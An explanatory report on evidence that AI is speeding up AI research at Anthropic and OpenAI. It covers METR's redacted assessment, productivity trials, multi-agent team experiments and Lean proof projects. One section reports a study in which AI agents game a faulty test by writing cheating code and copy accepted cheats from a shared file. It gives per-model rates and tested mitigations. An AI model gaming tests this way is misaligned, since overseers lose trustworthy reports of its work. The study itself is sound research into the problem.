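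AI contributed mostly by helping people. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

METR also looked for the limits that sceptics expect, and saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This supports the expectation that the loop will continue, but METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed data, and it has little confidence in its final view.

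METR lists several reasons it could be wrong about the pace. AECI mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, so the models may have improved less at messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. METR could also be underestimating the pace, since some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that there are few questions left that the best models get wrong.

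### What readers have to take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it cut most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR could disclose only that this had happened and which conclusions depended on the missing material. Readers can roughly check the trend in public models' scores, but not METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration or for seeing no bottleneck.

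Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other companies "a roadmap". He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

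Seeing the redacted evidence in full would not settle everything. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together.

A case from August shows how much an outside reader can add. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

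METR disclosed its own conflicts of interest. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it received free use of the company's models and depends on companies for access, which it might lose by criticising them. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. In METR's favour, the finding went against its expectations. It had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends partly on growth in compute.

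### One jump or a steeper climb?

Anthropic could have beaten its old trend for a year without doing research any faster, by training one unusually strong model and then improving at the old pace from that higher starting point. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, looked like it might be such a model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it may have had more training compute than expected from the trend, since leaks described it as belonging to a new tier above the company's Opus models. If so, progress might slow again as compute returned to its trend. METR's finding on training compute counts against this explanation, but readers cannot check it.

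The unreleased models are a better test. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. These models should have improved on Mythos Preview at the old pace if it was a one-off, and faster if research has sped up. thezvi argues that the public models alone could still be explained by a single step with no change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimate of the acceleration from 1.7, in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9.

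A jump and a faster pace can also occur together. In the LessWrong forum thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a large jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits well. The recent trend in the graph is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the acceleration. The table shows what each reading predicts for the six months after the jump.

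| Reading | Points a year | Points gained in six months |
|---|---|---|
| A jump, then the old pace | 15 | 8 |
| A jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 25 | 12 |
| METR's steeper trend, without a separate jump | 29 | 15 |

A few models could be enough to distinguish eight points from 15. But the two faster readings differ by only two or three points, not much more than the 1.6 to 1.7 points between internal and public models that dprkay takes to be versions of the same underlying model. The internal models therefore make it hard to believe in a one-time jump with no speedup afterwards, but they do not yet show whether the pace rose by 60% or 90%.

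The steeper trend may also be real but have a different cause. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were then too weak to help much. Since each company has sped up once, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may come from the same change in training, made later.

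This fits METR's view that other causes played a large role in late 2025, and it would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. It does not explain why METR, after seeing the internal data, thinks AI now accounts for most of the difference. A late switch to a better training method should give Anthropic one new, steady pace, whereas AI assistance should keep raising the pace as the assistants improve, unless research gets harder at least as quickly.

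### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI doubled the speed of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their work is only one of the inputs. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the researchers' speedup. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

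Cotra's calculation treats the growth rate of effective compute as the speed of overall progress. If training compute doubles *c* times a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles *a* times, effective compute doubles *c* + *a* times. For overall progress to go twice as fast while training compute grows as before, efficiency has to supply all the extra doublings. Its new rate is 2(*c* + *a*) − *c* = *c* + 2*a*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times the old one. Efficiency would therefore have to improve three times as fast if it and compute had contributed equally, or 2.5 times as fast if it had contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. That may be too low, because the growth rates behind the earlier estimate of the loop gain, about 4.5-fold a year for compute and threefold for efficiency, give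 a factor of 3.4.

To convert algorithmic progress into labour, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute count equally, in a formula where a fourfold rise in labour alone doubles output. The increase in labour is therefore the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or four- to ninefold. This estimate depends heavily on the weight given to labour. The weight of 0.55 below comes from Ryan Greenblatt and appears in a post by Kwa (2026) about Anthropic's code. The weight of one-third is researchers' approximate share of the cost of training models.

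| Weight of labour | Algorithmic progress 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.33 | 8 | 16 | 27 |

The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. If the elasticity were 0.83, with equal weights, algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast would take nearly eight times the labour. If it were 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace. So if Anthropic really has sped up by a factor of 2.5, and AI's help works like extra labour, experiment compute must be less of a bottleneck than the lowest elasticity estimates imply.

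Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute was enough to keep progress steady. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, and Anthropic cannot hire people much faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months the necessary uplift might be about tenfold, though she says this is very uncertain.

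The adjustment could easily be larger. Suppose that efficiency used to triple each year and that the return to research is one, meaning that a 1% gain in efficiency makes the next gain of the same size take 1% more research effort, and that researchers do not get in each other's way. Algorithmic progress at 2.5 times its old pace would then need 6.3 times the labour at the start, about 14 times after three months and more than 30 times after six. Hardly anyone believes that AI has made Anthropic's researchers 30 times as productive. Either the effort needed for further gains is rising more slowly than assumed here, or AI has sped up algorithmic progress by less than 2.5 times.

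Cotra stresses that a tenfold uplift would mean researchers doing everything ten times as fast, as if they lived through ten days for every day outside. This is different from giving each researcher nine assistants, and no amount of hiring could achieve it. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. She also extrapolates the speed-up into the coming year, which is much more speculative than the inference to labour.

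### How well OpenAI's models predict text

Another sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI, at an earlier stage of training. In November 2026 the company published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss is a penalty for each next piece of text, and it is larger the lower the probability the model gave that piece. If a model gives the right word a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69, and if it gives a quarter, the penalty is 1.39. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely options, so a loss of 0.69 is equivalent to guessing between two words. OpenAI tested the models on its own code, which they had not seen.

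From this record, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its training compute, would suggest a slowdown. If every tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by a tenth, for example, the loss would go from 1.00 to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73, and each drop would be smaller than the last. Steady growth in compute therefore cannot explain a steeper fall.

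The record provides less evidence about why the fall got steeper, and OpenAI credits only some of it to automation. The sevenfold figure also depends on the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which Toby Ord suspects is partly a measurement error. If the loss actually fell twice as fast as recorded from 2022 to 2025, the acceleration would be 3.5-fold.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who worked on the early scaling laws, objects to the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he published Anthropic's figures but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. The stagnation from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 supports his argument, since GPT-5.2 was far more capable and most of the difference must have come from later stages of training. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, for instance by training on text that closely resembles the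 test.

His remaining objection is that limits based on perplexity, which OpenAI had proposed, would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That is a reason not to base regulation on perplexity, but it is not evidence about whether pretraining has sped up. A sudden improvement in pretraining is still useful evidence alongside METR's assessment, because tuning a model for benchmarks late in training would not produce it.

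### Why busier researchers are weak evidence

Companies find it much easier to measure activity than progress. One measure of activity is the code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day, which has risen eightfold. Kwa estimated that this would make a researcher who used to spend half the working day on code about 2.8 (√8) times as productive. The estimate assumes that output depends equally on code and on everything else, and that AI speeds up only the coding.

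This answer barely changes with how easily code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, people would spend less of their time coding as AI sped it up, so they would write eight times as much code only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast. They would then be 2.75 times as productive overall. If code is a good substitute, they would spend most of their day coding, so AI would have to make coding only about five times as fast, and they would be 2.9 times as productive overall.

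The eightfold figure is the weaker part. AI may write more lines to do the same job. Kwa's rough estimate, from an earlier METR study, is 1.83 times as many, which would cut the real increase in code to 4.4-fold and the productivity gain to about twofold. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as a tool that diagrams all the tasks in a project. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times, and notes that others at METR disagree.

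Applying Cotra's steps forwards from 2.5 makes algorithmic progress about 1.6 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast if compute and algorithms had contributed equally. That is the bottom of METR's range. The two estimates can be reconciled, because Kwa's figure covers only help with code and Anthropic's models improved after the spring, but the code data alone give no reason to expect a doubling.

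Staff surveys give much higher numbers. Anthropic employees claimed a twelvefold gain from an unreleased model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. The figures come from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated them as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Cotra notes that 12 is close to her estimate of ten, but her estimate is a guess.

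The estimate of 9% per ECI point rests on a spring 2026 report of a fourfold productivity gain, which had already drawn skepticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them in exchange for technical staff who worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The post calls this very unlikely.

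People may also report how much faster they work when the question that matters is how much more valuable their work has become. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers were in the value of their work. When METR asked the same people about speed, the median answer was three times. Someone who builds an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week might correctly report the time saved, even if the chart hardly mattered.

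METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew the research on such overstatement, reported the smallest gains of any group.

#### The trial that found a slowdown

METR had good reason to distrust such answers. In the first half of 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 of their own tasks. The developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

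The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, and METR's later data suggest a speedup instead. METR (2026) reports on a larger trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result excludes a small slowdown.

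METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. By then many developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants left some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

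The slowdown no longer holds, but people's errors in estimating AI's effect on their own speed are still a reason for caution. In 2025 their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points, and nobody has since shown that they have improved. Randomised trials are the best way to avoid this error, but they get harder to run as the tools improve, because fewer people are willing to work without them.

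### Discoveries that outsiders can count

If AI is speeding up research in general, published discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected every record of discoveries its researchers could find and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

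The clearest change was in computer security, where researchers look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers could exploit. The table shows how many vulnerabilities the makers of four widely used products disclosed.

| Product | All of 2025 | 2026, up to the date shown |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data over the internet | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts connections | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
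| The Firefox browser | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft's products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

For cURL, 15 of the 36 flaws showed signs of AI help, and 12 of those 15 were of low severity. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws rose by 45% on the previous six months, while the number that attackers are known to have used rose by 10%. Attackers sometimes take years to use a flaw, so the gap may close, but for now it suggests that the number of discoveries can grow faster than their importance.

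METR found that mathematics had probably accelerated, though this was hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, but a paper may contain very little. In 2026, AI helped to solve three problems from five well-known lists. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration because solutions had always been rare. The study predates the autumn's results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November, so the case for acceleration is now much stronger.

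The evidence closest to AI research is the least encouraging. METR tracked seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms and saw no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, gained 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in its four yearly releases from 2022 to 2025. AI contributed to two of the efforts. It supplied five improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun, and an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the 2.59-second record for training a small image classifier by about 23%. Neither contribution was unusually large for its contest.

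METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", because companies keep announcing that their AI has improved their own software. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with making a model generate text more than 15% more efficiently. Companies may be keeping larger gains to themselves. Anthropic has limited what outsiders can do by restricting Claude Fable 5's help with building frontier language models. People may also have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than on using it to find faster algorithms.

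Some of the seven efforts are also very mature. Mathematicians, for example, have barely reduced the theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices since 2010, so a flat line there is weak evidence about younger fields. The two training contests are closer to what AI companies do, and METR has published its data in a form it can keep updating. Since August, outsiders have gained access to much stronger models. If the speed-up at Anthropic comes from better AI researchers, rather than mainly from methods and compute that only a large company has, the records in those two contests should soon start to fall faster.

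## What evidence shows about organising people and AI agents

Anthropic's models could have started improving faster because the company's AI systems got better, because its staff learned to organise work around them, or both. Company-wide trends cannot separate these causes, but an experiment can if it changes only how the agents work together and keeps the model, tasks and computing budget the same.

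### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran such an experiment with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with at most four agents. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and the system joined their answers without comparing them. A central team had a lead agent that divided the task, checked the parts and combined them. In a decentralised team, every agent discussed the task with every other. A hybrid team had a lead agent and some direct discussion between the other agents. All the designs had the same tools, instructions and maximum budget, so each team member could take fewer steps than the single agent.

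The table gives the single agent's average success rate, and how much higher or lower two kinds of team scored relative to it.

| Kind of task | One agent | Independent team | Central team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
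| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |

In financial analysis, the central team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. Decentralised teams came close, and did best on web research (9% better than one agent) and office tasks (6% better). Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at planning and at fixing bugs. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the average effect over all tasks and team designs was −0.3%.

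Judging by the agents' logs, the difference may come from how easily each task can be divided. For a financial question, one agent could read the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the effects on its operations, while the lead agent put the findings together. Building a wall in Minecraft takes three steps, and each depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A centrally coordinated team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes an instant, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent had anything useful to do, and the team spent much of its budget on messages.

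On financial analysis, how the agents were arranged mattered more than which model they used. Working alone, OpenAI's models succeeded on 47% of the tasks and Google's on 28%. In central teams they succeeded on 79% and 74%, so Google's models in teams did far better than OpenAI's alone. This is the most favourable of the six cases, but each company's single agents and teams differed only in their arrangement, so the arrangement must have caused the gain.

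Teams also took more turns than single agents, from 58% more in independent teams to 515% more in hybrid teams. Kim and colleagues report that errors caused 17 times as much extra work in independent teams as in single agents, compared with 4.4 times in central teams, where the parts were checked. These figures estimate wasted effort from the logs, and they make the teams sound worse than they were. The teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

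Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents start to hurt once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. If so, each better AI model reduces the value of teamwork on a given set of tasks, and a company would gain from teams only by moving on to harder work. The threshold is uncertain, however, because it comes from dividing one estimated coefficient by another, and the first is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two of the three kinds of task below 45% also gained little or nothing from most teams. The researchers' statistical model is better at choosing a design than at predicting scores. It picked the best design in 87% of held-out cases, while a rule that considered only the AI model's ability picked it in 54%.

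The experiment measures success within a fixed budget, but a research lab often adds agents to finish sooner and accepts the extra cost. The agents were also much weaker than today's. The best used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Kim and colleagues found similar preferences between designs when they tried newer models.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) later tested larger teams of agents on building web applications. The number of tokens each agent used was lowest in teams of about eight. Beyond that size, coordination used more tokens than the extra agents saved. Tokens per agent is an odd measure, though, because a company pays for the whole team. Suppose four agents use 10 million tokens each to build an application, and eight agents use 7 million each to build the same one. The larger team uses 56 million tokens in total, while the smaller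 team uses 40 million.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes a more useful test, which is to compare two designs that differ by one agent and ask whether that agent's contribution is worth its cost. By this test, the eighth agent might not be worth adding, or it might be worth a great deal if it brought the launch forward by a week.

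### Thirty thousand theorems in eleven days

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents working together wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> = *c*<sup>n</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, and his proof is one of the most complicated in mathematics. The agents rewrote a simplified version of it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Their success is surprising if coordination starts to dominate at around eight agents.

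The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. These attempts produced only about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof. The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, had built with colleagues. Peng's laboratory at Columbia University, DAPLab (2026), describes the platform's central idea as one tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

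In Prove2Me, each agent chose an unproved statement from the tree to work on next. Suppose theorem A follows from B and C. One agent could prove B while a second proved C and a third proved A assuming B and C. The agents did not have to communicate, because the one proving A needed only the statements of B and C. Prove2Me kept statements and proofs in separate files, so Lean could check pieces without reprocessing the whole project. It also stored an English description of each theorem, which let agents find and reuse earlier work.

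In 11 days the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them. They produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. Peng's role was to give occasional instructions about priorities, such as to push for one of the main supporting theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has no gaps and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

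This was not a controlled experiment. The agents that succeeded could build on some of the earlier agents' work, and Peng had helped design the platform credited with their success. Still, the reversal was striking, and the explanation fits the logs of the failed attempts. Anthropic staff later used Prove2Me to prove Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The proof took three days and used three personal Claude subscriptions.

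Another project split an even longer proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. According to Scientific American (2015), the human proof fills some 15,000 pages (some people put it closer to 10,000), and more than 100 authors published it in hundreds of journal articles. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

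The proof's length had made the job unsuitable for people. One contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) thought it hopeless to ask humans to do it, and had suggested the classification two years earlier as a standard challenge for AI because its arguments are more elementary than those behind Fermat's Last Theorem. The original project had depended on mathematicians trusting work they could not all check. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker treat trust and consensus as central to the project's history.

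#### What the proof checker does for the team

A mechanical checker removes most of the need to trust whoever wrote a proof. If each of the 29,500 theorems in the Fermat proof had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the proof would contain about 30 errors, and one could be enough to invalidate the whole proof. Without a checker, a person would have to find them by reading 13 million lines. Lean rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so a careless agent wastes its own time but cannot damage anyone else's work.

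People still have to check that the final theorem means what they intend. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement is about whole numbers, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that it matched the version in Lean's standard library. The classification takes more care, because its statement has to describe every family of simple groups correctly.

Research on AI models rarely divides into such independent pieces. An agent might report that a new way of filtering data raises a small model's scores by 2%, but the gain may disappear in a larger model or alongside someone else's change. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements to a model can be worth much less together than their separate gains suggest. Theorems don't interfere with each other in this way. A lab that divided its research among a thousand agents would still have to run experiments to find out which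 of their results worked together.

The proof projects also started with a known route. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to do the same job, told The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that the result shows nothing new about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Large teams may still be useful when the route is unknown. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2026 that 10,000 OpenAI agents had found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. That result was new, and Lean checked it too.

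### When a shared record spreads cheating

In the proof projects, agents could safely build on any accepted work because the checker was sound. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when the checker has a fault. The 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, used programming problems that included one incorrect test, which correct code failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break the instructions and cheat by writing code designed to pass the test.

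When working alone, 7% of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams of four or 16 with a shared file of everyone's latest code, which marked each piece as accepted or rejected. A third of these agents cheated in the first round, before the file contained anything. He traced this to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and instructions without the sentence.

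Of the agents who saw a cheat listed as accepted in the file, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. But what members of a live team see depends partly on how they have behaved, so better evidence comes from an experiment in which Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
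| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a company can't assume that switching models will solve the problem, because a model that behaved well in one setting may not do so in another. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

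Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take the acceptance as permission, or they may copy the cheat because it is the only working method they can see, since every honest solution has failed. Both seem to matter. When Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The drop supports the first explanation, and the copying that remained supports the second.

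An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. A review that catches nearly every violation may do little to prevent cheating if the rest of the team can read what it rejected.

Other parts of the arrangement helped more:

- A warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. An honest agent's note in the file, above its own code, made almost no difference.
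- After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the file had no label, but 82% did if the label said "accepted".
- Starting afresh removed most of the carry-over to new problems. After an accepted cheat on one problem, agents cheated on the next 70% of the time if they continued the same conversation, but 39% of the time if a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. The rate was 32% for agents whose first file had been empty.

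Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating did not always carry over.

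Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that no honest solution could pass, so the cheating rates are probably much higher than in everyday work. The comparisons are still causal, and they complicate Brooks's advice to let a whole team see every run. It might be safer to give agents a record of what failed without the code, although they would learn less from it.

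### Where the labs put their agents

AI companies have published far more about how much they use agents than about which arrangements work. Anthropic, however, describes its response to its code-review bottleneck, an automated Claude reviewer that now reads every proposed change before it joins the company's code. In Anthropic's retrospective analysis, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

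That would be useful, but the reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds. The test may also overstate how well the reviewer works on current code, because people wrote much of the code behind those incidents. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and a Claude reviewer may miss the kinds of mistake Claude makes as an author. Anthropic also reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year. Claude probably needs less correction now, but staff without enough time to review its work would also correct it less.

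Some of the new bottlenecks are outside the company. GitHub, where much of the world's software is stored, received about a billion code changes in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Other bottlenecks are hard to measure. One Anthropic employee said that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as getting a script to run, and that each question now put to Claude is "a lost bid for human collaboration". OpenAI's researchers also ask each other for less technical help than they used to. This saves time, but people who no longer ask may also stop hearing what others are working on.

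At OpenAI, the share of research compute going to internal coding models rose a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly have affected other experiments, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would have displaced many of them. The rise shows that OpenAI reallocated compute quickly, but outsiders can't tell how many experiments this displaced without knowing the starting share.

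Agent use has grown throughout OpenAI. The median researcher used 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to OpenAI. The increase was 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. Daily figures at OpenAI's public prices show that use also varies greatly between researchers. The August figures come from OpenAI's September report, the September figures from TechRadar and the October figures from OpenAI's November report.

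| Daily agent use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |
| Ratio | 12 | 7 | 10 |

At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000. OpenAI says the heaviest users are pulling further ahead. That is true since September, but the ratio was higher in August. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over 10% were running at least 16. Someone running 16 agents has half an hour for each in an eight-hour day.

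Heavy use of agents does not prove a high return. If researchers at the 90th percentile got ten times as much done as the median researcher, their spending would be well worth it. But they may already have been the most productive, or may do work that suits agents, such as monitoring many training runs. Some may just be leaving agents running. OpenAI calls such measures easy to collect and hard to interpret. It adds that experiments per researcher rose at the same time as a large increase in available compute, so agents may not be the cause. METR's NanoGPT test also found weak returns to spending more on agents.

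A policy change at OpenAI suggests that an AI lab can reorganise in days, while a factory owner needed years. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its strongest model, Astra, to more secure research environments. In the following week the compute for reinforcement-learning work on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers increased the compute for other models by 17%. This made up about 85% of the loss, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. Other changes that week could have affected these figures, and the replacement experiments may have been less valuable.

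### Ordinary firms, and the experiment the labs lack

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks other companies have to reorganise too. In The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*, he says that in December 2025 models went from doing about 20% of typical engineering tasks to about 80%, and that "you absolutely need to retool your workflow around these AIs." Anthropic has written that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000.

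In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment. Brockman could argue that these firms bought the tools without changing how they work, as the first factories to use electric motors did, while a sceptic could argue that the tools do little for most businesses however they are organised. The survey is consistent with both explanations because it recorded what executives noticed and was not an experiment. Executives may also miss a gain of a few per cent, especially if staff use the time they save for other things.

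Some firms have learned that rewarding AI use is a mistake. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that Uber encouraged its staff to use as much AI as they could, spent its whole annual AI budget in four months and then had to cap what they could spend. Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks after costs soared, partly because people outside engineering were using it for jobs such as turning PDFs into slides. Prices per token roughly halved between June and early September, so some of this waste now costs less.

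Comparing firms that reorganised around AI with firms that did not would not settle whether reorganising helps, since better-run firms are more likely to do it. A field experiment could avoid this problem by giving a group of firms the same AI tools and teaching a randomly chosen half how to rebuild their work around them. If the taught firms then grew faster, the difference could be attributed to the teaching. The result would be less informative about AI labs, whose staff already know the tools well and whose output is much harder to measure than sales.

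The causal evidence relevant to AI labs comes from small teams of agents on short tasks, and the evidence from real research is nearly all correlational. METR (2026) considers it very difficult to run an experiment that accurately compares researchers' productivity with and without AI. It also notes that most benchmarks of AI research skill have no human baseline, or only one from people who worked for 8 or 40 hours.

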